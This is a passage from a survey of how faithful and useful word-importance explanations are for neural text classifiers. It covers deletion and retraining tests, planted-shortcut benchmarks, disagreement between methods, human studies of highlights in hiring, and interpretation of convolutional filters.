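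For the linear classifier, the summary is the list of word relevances. The network reached 0.8076 and the linear classifier 0.7978, a difference significant only at the lenient 0.10 level. The network's result also depends on giving each of the 300 numbers in an embedding its own relevance. With one score per word, as in a heat map, the network reached 0.7847, below the linear classifier.

A more basic weakness is that the measure doesn't test which words the classifier used. The scores are for the predicted class, so the summaries can reveal the prediction, which may be why both figures are so close to the classifiers' accuracy of about 80 percent. A method that highlighted typical words of the predicted class would do well even if the classifier had ignored those words. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network is more comprehensible to humans, but they didn't test this with human participants.

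### Texts unlike anything in training

Deleting 50 words from a 100-word post leaves a text that is half blank. The network never trained on such texts, so it may misclassify them because the input is strange rather than because the deleted words were important. Comparing the result with deleting 50 random words controls for the number of blanks, but not for where they fall or which phrases they break.

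In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on classification tasks in the usual way and then replaced every word of a test document with a mask token. A classifier that sees no words should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse, so the masks themselves must have pushed it towards wrong answers.

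*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection into its definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful only if they predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and only if training prepared the model for those changes. By this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary classifier can't establish faithfulness, even if accuracy falls sharply.

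Deletion tests can also give contradictory results for the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top words, and should be small. Take the classifier that adds 2 points for "nurse", "RN" or both, and suppose a method ranks "nurse" first in an application with both. Removing "nurse" changes nothing because "RN" remains, so the method fails on comprehensiveness, but it gets a perfect result on sufficiency because keeping only "nurse" preserves all 2 points. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods such as integrated gradients pass this test by construction, so passing doesn't show whether they credit the right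 words.

### Retraining after deletion

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the problem of strange inputs when testing scores for images. The researcher removes the parts that the scores rank as important from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Inputs with gaps are not strange to the new model, because it was trained on them. If it is less accurate than a model trained with random parts missing, the scores had found something important.

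The test is inconclusive when the data contain the same evidence twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so the retrained model does just as well. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore recalculated the scores after each round of masking and retraining. Without "great", the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method will rank "liked" highly and the next round will mask it. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable clues among 16 inputs, the test with recalculated scores removed the clues in the ideal order, while the original test did not.

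They applied the repeated test to eight collections of text, masking another 10 percent of the tokens in each round. In the table below, 0 means a method did no better than random masking, and 100 means performance fell immediately to the level of a fully masked text. The gradient column uses the length of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as the squared gradient.

| Task | Network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
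|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of film reviews | LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Opinion of film reviews | RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in medical records | LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes in medical records | RoBERTa | not tested | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

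Integrated gradients did best on film reviews and worst on the medical records, though the margins of error on the records were wide. On sentence pairs, it came first with RoBERTa but did worse than random masking with the LSTM. It also took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and its theoretical advantages don't guarantee that the extra computation will produce better results. Attention did well on most tasks, which counts against the claim that attention weights can't serve as explanations. But this LSTM had a single attention layer whose weights apply directly to the words' positions, so the result doesn't carry over to a transformer, which has many attention heads in many layers.

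Masking the first 10 or 20 percent of tokens caused most of the damage. The scores were better at picking out a few important words than at ranking the rest, so a heat map that colours every word in fine gradations may suggest more precision than the scores have.

Retraining also has a fault, because the masks can reveal a text's correct class. Madsen and colleagues calculated the scores for each text's correct class. If "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review, the program masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" means a positive review, which raises its accuracy. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

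A more serious limitation for an employer is that every round produces a new model, so the test measures how well a scoring method suits a type of network and a task. It can't show whether the scores are right for the classifier that rejected an applicant.

### Classifiers trained to expect masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid retraining the classifier by including masked documents in its original training. They leave half of each batch of documents intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100 percent, in each of the others. On 16 collections, this did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text, although training sometimes took about twice as long. They also ran a statistical test to check whether masked documents produced unusual values inside the network. Only the classifiers trained with masking passed consistently, apart from a few results on fully masked text.

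They could then delete words from the finished classifier itself. The table gives results for short sentences from film reviews. Each figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between performance after masking random words and performance after masking the words the method ranked highest.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of words | 56.4 |
| Masking one word at a time, with sign | 51.6 |
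| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 |
| Masking one word at a time, sign ignored | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients, sign ignored | 13.7 |
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 |

Keeping the sign of the scores made a large difference. With signed scores, the program can remove only the words that support the correct class, until the remaining words push the classifier to the opposite answer. Without the sign, the program also removes words that count against the correct class.

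The strong result for masking one word at a time is less impressive because the test itself measures the effect of masking. The search at the top of the table had an even greater advantage because it looked directly for the order that would do best in the test. These results are useful to an applicant who wants to know what the classifier would have decided without a certain word. They are weaker evidence about which method best divides the credit for a decision among the words.

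The team also could not show that training with masks makes scores more faithful. That would require running the same deletion test on an ordinary classifier, where by their own argument the test is invalid. Only the developer of a classifier can use the approach, since an employer that rents a finished service cannot change how it was trained.

### Planting the answer

A researcher who changes the training data can know in advance which words should score highly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added 20 percent more examples to sets of film reviews and online comments. The added examples contained invented tokens that determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

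They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the planted tokens, each got at least 99.7 percent right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50 percent, the same as guessing. Only the planted tokens could have produced the difference. The table gives the share of planted tokens in short film-review sentences that each method ranked at the top.

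| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found one token of the pair and missed the other. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that let information skip past them. Squared gradients, which rank words in the same order as gradient length, did worse than LRP on newsgroup posts, but Bastings and colleagues didn't include LRP in their tests.

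Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut the result for a single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients, the result could depend heavily on the reference input. On full-length reviews with one planted token, a reference made of mask tokens gave 0.99 and one made of padding gave 0.28. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 barely helped.

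LIME was never the best method on BERT for these sentences, but it was reasonably good in all four columns, which is encouraging for anyone auditing a rented screening service. It needed enough altered copies, however. With an ordered pair in full-length reviews, LIME reached 0.44 on BERT with 100 copies and 0.70 with 1,000.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The task is also easier than most real ones, because an invented token that determines the class on its own is stronger evidence than any word in a job application. A method that misses such a token is unlikely to be reliable for subtler evidence, but finding it does not guarantee that a method will work when forty ordinary words each contribute a little.

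Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used real words in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" also appears with "he" and "his". A classifier has to distinguish the versions, which differ only in their gendered words and small changes in grammar. The benchmark measures the share of the total score that a method gives to the gendered words.

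Integrated gradients, LIME and a gradient-based variant of SHAP did best on BERT. In the harder task, where only the gender of the sentence's subject changes, most methods gave less than a quarter of the total score to the right words, even though the classifiers were over 90 percent accurate. Retraining BERT's embeddings on the balanced sentences moved more of the score onto gendered words. In a small network trained only on these sentences, gradient times input did best, so the ranking again depended on the network.

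The length of the gradient did very well in the test by Bastings and colleagues but wasn't among the best methods in *GECOBench*. The two tests measure success differently, which may explain part of this. A method gets a perfect result in the Bastings test if it ranks the planted tokens first, while *GECOBench* also penalizes it for spreading small scores over the rest of the sentence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct score. Wilming and colleagues define it by the data, so a word should get a score only if it is statistically associated with the class. None of the methods matched a simple list of such associations, which ignores the classifier. Suppose BERT had learned from its earlier training to associate "kitchen" with women, and this still shifted its output slightly. A faithful method would give "kitchen" a score, which would lower the method's result on the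 benchmark. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this tension and treat low results partly as a sign of bias left in the model. But a developer can't tell from a low result alone whether the classifier or the scoring method is at fault.

### Methods that name different words

Many developers have no deletion test or planted word available, so they run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the scores, since each method uses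 its own scale.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared features in the two top-k lists ÷ k

Feature agreement is the share of top words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared words that are in the same position. If one method's top three words are "nurse", "ward" and "certificate" and another's are "certificate", "nurse" and "night", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero. In one study of six scoring methods, across four data sets and several types of model, including LSTMs, the methods often disagreed. When 24 data scientists were shown conflicting explanations in the same study, 86 percent of their answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't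 know what to do.

Bastings and colleagues give an example in which the scores for a word in a film review differed by method. For the same BERT classifier, "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence by the length of the gradient, the lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

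The methods measure different things, so they can disagree even if none of them is broken. An applicant may reasonably want to know both the effect of deleting a word and the word's share of the total score. Disagreement becomes a problem when someone mistakes one of these numbers for the other.

Agreement between methods is also poor evidence of faithfulness. In the planted-word tests on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference had identical results on all nine combinations of text and rule. On short sentences with one planted token, both found it only 29 percent of the time. A developer who ran both methods would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control in training. That would spare them conflicting lists, but it isn't obviously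 a remedy, because two methods can come to agree without either becoming more accurate.

### Recent tests on language models

Researchers still use deletion tests on newer and larger models, often to explain generated answers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces a method that traces an answer back through the model's intermediate steps. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the method beat a simpler way of combining the same scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average. The comparisons used 500 examples from two sets of questions. This is solid evidence that the new way of combining scores does better on deletion tests, but it is little help in deciding which word scores to trust when a model only has to answer "invite" or "reject".

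Deletion tests are also harder to interpret on large models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found a limit on how much removing the important sentences could change the output, because models can fill the gap with plausible text from memory. Similarly, if a language model can infer from ten years of ward nursing on a résumé that the applicant has a nursing licence, deleting the line about the licence may not change the output, even if the model had used that line.

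For classifiers, the older finding that has held up best is that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. For example, integrated gradients ranks first on BERT in *GECOBench*, but in the BERT tests by You and colleagues, its scores had almost no correlation with the effect of masking words. The result that LRP outperformed squared gradients still stands for the convolutional network that Arras and colleagues tested, but it is not a good basis for choosing a method for a transformer.

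An employer that screens applications with a general language model has fewer ways to test the scores, since it usually can't retrain the model or prepare it to handle masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that it may be enough to tell such a model in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted. They didn't test this, and a hiring model might well count a redacted line against the applicant.

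## Tests of word scores on people

People can often tell from highlighted words what a classifier decided, but the highlights seldom help them make more accurate decisions. In the experiment closest to hiring, highlights changed how fair people thought a classifier was and how often they overrode it, but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes. Readers also misjudge the scores, partly because of irrelevant details such as word length.

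### Guessing the classifier's output

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowdworkers film reviews and posts from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism, with the ten or twenty highest-scoring words highlighted. The workers had to guess which class a small neural network had chosen, even if they thought the network was wrong. The experiment collected 8,100 guesses from 445 workers on the reviews and 7,200 from 406 workers on the posts. Nguyen also ran a deletion test on the same network, counting how many words a program had to delete, highest score first, before the network changed its answer.

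| Method | Correct guesses, reviews (%) | Words deleted, reviews (%) | Correct guesses, posts (%) | Words deleted, posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 88.8 |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 79.8 | 19.7 | 74.0 | 53.3 |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85.1 | 6.6 | 76.1 | 25.9 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8 | 6.4 | 74.4 | 26.6 |
| Gradient, with sign | 85.1 | 6.4 | 79.0 | 22.3 |

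The network had misclassified 62 of the 162 reviews in the experiment. A worker who understood every review perfectly and ignored the highlights would therefore have guessed the network's answer 62 percent of the time. With the better methods, workers reached 85 to 87 percent, so they must have learned something about the network from the highlights. On the posts, the same calculation gives 69 percent, and workers reached only 79 percent with the best method.

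Highlights helped workers most when the network was wrong. For reviews that it had misclassified as negative, workers correctly guessed its output 35.5 percent of the time with ten random words highlighted, and 78.1 percent of the time with ten words chosen by single deletion. Such highlights would be useful to a developer who wants to know how a classifier goes wrong.

The deletion test only roughly predicted how well people did. On the reviews, LIME with 500 copies needed three times as many deletions as LIME with 5,000, yet the workers' accuracy was only about five points lower. Nguyen also compared individual documents, using the average fall in the network's confidence as the program deleted up to ten words. On the reviews, this fall correlated with the share of workers who guessed correctly, with coefficients of 0.15 to 0.37. Nguyen calls such correlations moderate, but 0.15 seems weak.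 For one group of correctly classified posts, the correlation was negative.

The two measures can give different results, as they did for one e-mail from the atheism group. The network had assigned it to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "seminary", "thanks" and "question". Deleting a few of them changed the network's answer, so the highlights did well in the deletion test. But the workers guessed wrong, because the e-mail was obviously about atheism and few people would connect "thanks" with Christianity. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that counted against the network's answer, such as "atheists" in this e-mail.

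A related experiment in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) asked crowdworkers about words that lowered a classifier's confidence. The workers were better at judging whether removing those words would raise its confidence than at guessing the classifier's answer from the words that supported that answer. However, the two questions may not have been equally hard, and workers saw the classifier's answer and confidence before they were asked about removal.

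### Choosing a classifier and correcting its mistakes

Guessing the output is only one thing that a person might do with highlights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested three uses on convolutional networks much like Kim's. They recruited 367 crowdworkers for product reviews and 121 people, mostly students, for abstracts of scientific papers. The tasks were:

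- **Choosing a classifier.** Participants saw the same text with highlights from two networks, one clearly more accurate than the other, and chose the more reasonable one.
- **Justifying a prediction.** Participants saw only the three highest-scoring words or phrases, without the text, and guessed the class. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong.
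- **Investigating an uncertain prediction.** Participants saw the network's prediction, its probabilities and three pieces of evidence on each side, and guessed the true class.

A confident correct answer earned 1 point and an unsure correct answer earned 0.5. Wrong answers lost the same amounts. The table gives average scores for the abstracts. Each network had misclassified half of the texts in its task.

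| Method | Choosing | Justifying | Investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| LIME, single words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, single words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases of two to four words | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

LIME was by far the best method for justifying predictions but useless for investigating doubtful ones. It still scored 0.64 for justification on the abstracts the network had misclassified. That helps a developer who knows the prediction is wrong and wants to find out why. But a recruiter doesn't know it is wrong, and three persuasive words could make a wrong rejection look well founded.

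LRP's phrases helped somewhat with uncertain predictions. In one case, the network tentatively classified a computer science abstract as physics, giving the correct class a probability of only 0.07. LRP identified "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. A participant who recognised the phrase as computer science saw the mistake and confidently chose the right class. Even with LRP's phrases, the average score on misclassified abstracts was −0.26, so participants mostly failed to correct the network.

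Participants also found it hard to choose the better classifier. On product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. On abstracts, LRP's phrases scored 0.24 when both networks had classified the text correctly, but −0.01 when both were wrong. Participants tended to prefer the network with more highlighted passages, and some marked a network down for highlighting an awkward fragment that ran across two sentences, though neither feature has much to do with which network is more accurate.

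### Misreading the colours

Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead if the reader misreads it from the heat map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by colouring the words of 150 short reviews at random. They asked 50 crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. Because the colours were random, the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word and the sentence.

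Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But several other factors also mattered:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise came from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Words that express strong approval or disapproval got higher ratings, apparently because readers mixed their own view of the review with the model's.
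- Ratings increased as the workers progressed through the 150 sentences.

The workers' comments support the third point. One noticed that a full stop was red but couldn't see why it would matter, and rated it 3. Another treated very pale colours as no colour, and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname.

The effects of word length, sentence length and practice reappeared when 25 German speakers rated sentences in a fact-checking task. In a third study, with 60 participants, word length still had an effect when the scores came from integrated gradients instead of being random. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and practice with Wikipedia texts, using both random and SHAP scores. The distortion therefore occurs with more than one scoring method and more than one kind of text.

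In the nurse's application, LRP ranked "no" well above "certificate", but "no" may look less important than it was because a two-letter word has little coloured area.

Schuff and colleagues also displayed each score as a bar of fixed width above the word, which removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings removed the effect of practice, but word length still distorted readings in a different way. Neither display fixed most of the other problems. A developer can still adopt the bars easily, since they require no change to the classifier or the scoring method.

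### Occupation predictions from short biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how highlights affect people's decisions. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It records each person's gender and which of 28 occupations they have. Gender was taken from the pronouns "she" and "he", so the dataset leaves out non-binary people. Recruiters who search for candidates online often have a similar task, inferring a person's occupation from free text.

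The original work on the collection found that classifiers make different errors for men and women, and that these differences roughly match the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. For example, classifiers misclassify female surgeons more often than male surgeons. The gap remained when the classifier did not use pronouns or other explicit signs of gender.

Schoeffer and colleagues used only the biographies of professors and teachers. Men make up 55 percent of the professors in the collection and 40 percent of the teachers. The team trained two logistic classifiers with no words in common. One used words relevant to the occupation, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband", but also "dance" and "engineering". The team produced the highlights with LIME and kept the classifiers simple so that the highlights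 would be faithful.

The experiment then went as follows:

1. The team picked 14 biographies on which the two classifiers made the same predictions with similar confidence. Eight predictions were correct. The other six were errors that fit the stereotype, with three female professors classified as teachers and three male teachers as professors.
2. They randomly divided 600 people, recruited online, into three groups. One group saw the predictions without highlights, one with occupation words highlighted and one with gendered words highlighted.
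3. Each participant decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.
4. The two groups with highlights then rated the fairness of the classifier's procedures from 1 to 5.

| | No highlights | Occupation words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 59.5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Judged fairness (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
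| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers (percentage points) | 19.3 | wider | 9.7 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have got 57.1 percent right, so no group did much better than the classifier alone.

People rated the classifier a full point fairer when they saw "research" highlighted than when they saw "she", although both groups had received the same recommendations, including the same stereotyped mistakes. Leaving out gendered words hadn't prevented the classifier from making those mistakes. An employer could raise recruiters' opinion of a biased system just by choosing which words to display.

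Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 percent of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31 percent. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the research, that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when gendered words were highlighted than when occupation words were. But people who distrusted the classifier overrode more of both its correct and its mistaken recommendations, in about the same proportion.

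Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3 percent of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9 percent of male professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, because participants made fewer of these errors about women and more about men. Highlighting occupation words widened the gap, because they made fewer of these errors about men. Highlighting gendered words therefore made the final decisions fairer if the aim is to spread errors evenly, but it didn't make participants better at recognising who was a professor.

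The experiment provides only limited evidence about recruiters. The participants were members of the public, and the team had excluded biographies that seemed too easy to classify. If the remaining texts didn't contain enough information to tell a teacher from a professor, no highlighting could have helped much. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, whereas highlights from a real classifier would probably include both gendered and occupation words in the same application.

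### Trust without better decisions

A highlighted word shows what the classifier used, not whether its answer is right. "Research" is sensible evidence for a professor, but it also appears in the biographies of teachers who do research. A reader who checks only whether the highlighted words seem relevant will approve in both cases. Trust can rise even when an explanation gives no information about the classifier. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

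Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do with a recommendation. More reliance can improve accuracy even if readers can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose they accept the same share of recommendations whether the classifier is right or wrong. With two classes, their accuracy is:

accuracy = share accepted × classifier's accuracy + share overridden × (1 − classifier's accuracy)

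If highlights lead readers to accept 95 percent of a classifier's predictions instead of 80 percent, whether or not the predictions are right, the readers' accuracy rises from 74 to 86 percent when the classifier is right 90 percent of the time. It falls from 44 to 41 percent when the classifier is right only 40 percent of the time. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make highlights look informative when they have only made people accept more predictions.

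The classifiers in the biography experiment were right on 57 percent of the cases shown. At that level, accepting more recommendations hardly changes people's accuracy, so a large improvement could only have come from overriding the incorrect ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the highlights than it would have been with a very accurate classifier.

Other experiments have mostly had similar results. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions in most experiments. They also cite an exception, an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. People could have improved because they relied more on an accurate system, so the gain alone doesn't show that they had learned to recognise its errors.

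Highlights are more likely to help when they make a recommendation easier to check, according to Schoeffer and colleagues, who draw on Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). For example, a recruiter who reads the nurse's full application with "certificate" highlighted as a point in favour will see the "no" before it and can correct the mistake. In a list of top-scoring words, the same word would look like a good reason to invite the applicant. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni likewise recommend showing LRP's words with the surrounding text.

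### Studies with HR professionals

Most research with recruiters has tested explanations of features other than the words of an application. In *Explainable Career Path Predictions using Neural Models*, Schellingerhout, Medentsiy and Marx used neural networks and data from the employment agency Randstad to predict a person's next job from up to 25 earlier ones, along with education, skills and CVs. The explanations showed which features mattered and at what point in the career. Recruiters found them understandable and useful, and the explainable networks performed about as well as the others. This is encouraging for adoption, but a recruiter can find an explanation useful and still not notice when the prediction is wrong.

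*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) compared what HR managers thought of explanations with how well they understood them. In the experiment, 410 managers based in Germany saw a plain recruiting dashboard and versions with one of three additions: the most important features, a description of what would have to change for a different recommendation, or a summary of the model's general criteria. Managers' knowledge of AI affected how helpful and trustworthy they found the explanations, but those who knew more about AI understood the dashboards less well by an objective measure. This correlation doesn't show that training managers in AI would make them understand less, but it does mean that an employer can't rely on its most AI-literate recruiters to read the explanations correctly.

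## What hidden features in text classifiers respond to

If people could name the hidden features that a neural classifier adds up, they could check the classifier as a whole instead of one application at a time. Some of these features match a familiar concept, but many respond to several unrelated patterns. A name that describes a feature well in one collection of texts can also be wrong in another.

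### How researchers inspect a hidden feature

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record the feature's value for each one.
2. Sort the texts by that value and keep those at the top.
3. Trace each value back to the words that produced it. In a convolutional network with max-pooling, these words are a single n-gram.
4. Propose a name for what the n-grams have in common.
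5. Test the name on new texts. The feature should be high on texts that fit the name and low on texts that don't.

The last step is easy to skip. Suppose the top phrases for the hospital's filter are "no certificate", "no licence" and "no diploma", so a developer names it "missing qualification". On new applications, the filter also reaches 1.1 on "Criminal convictions: no", not far below its 1.4 for "no certificate". The name is wrong because the filter mostly responds to the word "no".

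*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes several ways to test whether a name fits a feature. Researchers can set a threshold and compare the texts above it with the texts that contain the concept, or use the feature's value to predict whether the concept is present and measure how often the prediction is right. They can also build artificial texts that maximize the feature's value. Comparing whole collections reveals errors that the highest-scoring texts alone can't show. For example, if 40 of 100 new applications lack a qualification and the filter exceeds its threshold on 50, of which 30 lack one, it misses 10 cases and raises 20 false alarms.

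### Filters that respond to several kinds of phrase

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, inspected networks much like Kim's, which they had trained to separate positive from negative reviews of films, electronic products and local businesses. They split each filter's value into the contributions of the individual words. Then, instead of looking only at the top few phrases, they took every phrase above a threshold and grouped the phrases by which positions contributed most. One filter from the network for business reviews responded to two kinds of phrase:

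| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 |

About 83 percent of the phrases were praise with an intensifying word, and the other 17 percent began with words like "go wrong". The second group makes sense because reviewers on Yelp, which supplied the texts, mostly wrote "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". Both groups are evidence for a positive review, but the only name that covers them is "phrases from positive reviews", which repeats the class. The filter is three words wide, so it would match "go wrong when" in the complaint "things go wrong when it's busy" and count it as praise.

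Filters can also respond to the absence of certain words. In the network for product reviews, one filter scored "is extremely useful" at 9.5 but "is not useful" at only 2.86, because "not" in the middle position contributed −3.4. A list of top phrases can't show this, because the suppressed phrases score too low to appear on it. Jacovi and colleagues found them by searching for low-scoring phrases that differed from a top phrase by one word.

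Their results also cast doubt on using artificial texts to find a filter's meaning. The real phrase with the highest value for one filter was "still working perfect", at 6.42. Choosing the best word for each position separately gives "saves delight invaluable", at 9.0. Words that rarely occur next to other high-scoring words can have high values by chance, because max-pooling almost never selects them and so they have little effect on the network's errors. An artificial phrase may therefore consist of words that played no part in the filter's normal operation.

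### Phrases that pooling selects by accident

Max-pooling passes on each filter's highest value, even when nothing in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues call phrases selected without a good match accidental. One favourable review described a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". A filter that counted towards a negative classification had its highest value on "looking and offers". Another filter for the negative class selected "good protection" followed by a padding token. An explanation that lists every selected phrase would present both as evidence against the product.

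To separate accidental phrases from deliberate ones, Jacovi and colleagues assigned each filter to the class that its output weights favoured most. They then looked for the lowest threshold at which a high value usually went with that class:

purity = texts above the threshold that the network assigned to the filter's class ÷ all texts above the threshold

They required a purity of 0.75 and set every value below the threshold to zero. This discarded about 44 percent of the pooled values in the network for film reviews, but accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99 percent of its values, so it had contributed almost nothing useful.

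Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that accidental phrases still influence the classifier's decision. They are right about individual cases. Without "no certificate" in the nurse's application, max-pooling would have selected the weak match "ward no", which would still have lowered the score by 0.45, enough to reject an applicant who would otherwise have scored 0.4. Removing accidental values can change some decisions without changing overall accuracy, because new errors and corrections can cancel out. The threshold is therefore useful for working out what a filter usually detects, but an explanation of one decision should keep the accidental phrases and mark them as weak matches.

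Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also note that the method only suits networks with a single layer after the pooling. With more layers, a filter can count towards different classes in different texts, so it has no fixed class to compare with the predictions.

### People switching off hidden features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested whether people can judge hidden features well enough to repair a classifier. Their convolutional networks had 30 filters and processed documents of 150 words. The method works as follows:

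1. For each filter, the program collects the n-grams that max-pooling selected in the training texts, which it can find with LRP. It displays them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values.
2. Ten crowdworkers look at the cloud and choose the class it suggests, or neither.
3. The program compares their answers with the filter's output weights. If the majority doesn't choose the class that the filter supports, the program switches the filter off by fixing its output weights at zero.
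4. The program retrains the output layer on the original data and leaves the filters unchanged.

The first experiment tested the quality of the workers' judgements. The team trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some filters would be poor. They ranked the filters by the workers' ratings and switched them off ten at a time. The table gives macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight.

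| Filters switched off | Opinion of restaurants | Type of product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The filters that people rated highest were the most important to the networks' performance. Switching off the lowest-rated filters improved the restaurant classifier slightly, but by less than the results varied between training runs. One of those filters got a low rating because some workers read its word cloud as praise, while the network used the filter as evidence for a negative review.

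The same experiment was less successful with recurrent networks. On restaurant reviews, switching off the highest-rated features barely changed macro F1, from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle group lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds didn't accurately show what those features responded to. A recurrent network's features depend on its running memory of the text, so their values can't be traced to one phrase.

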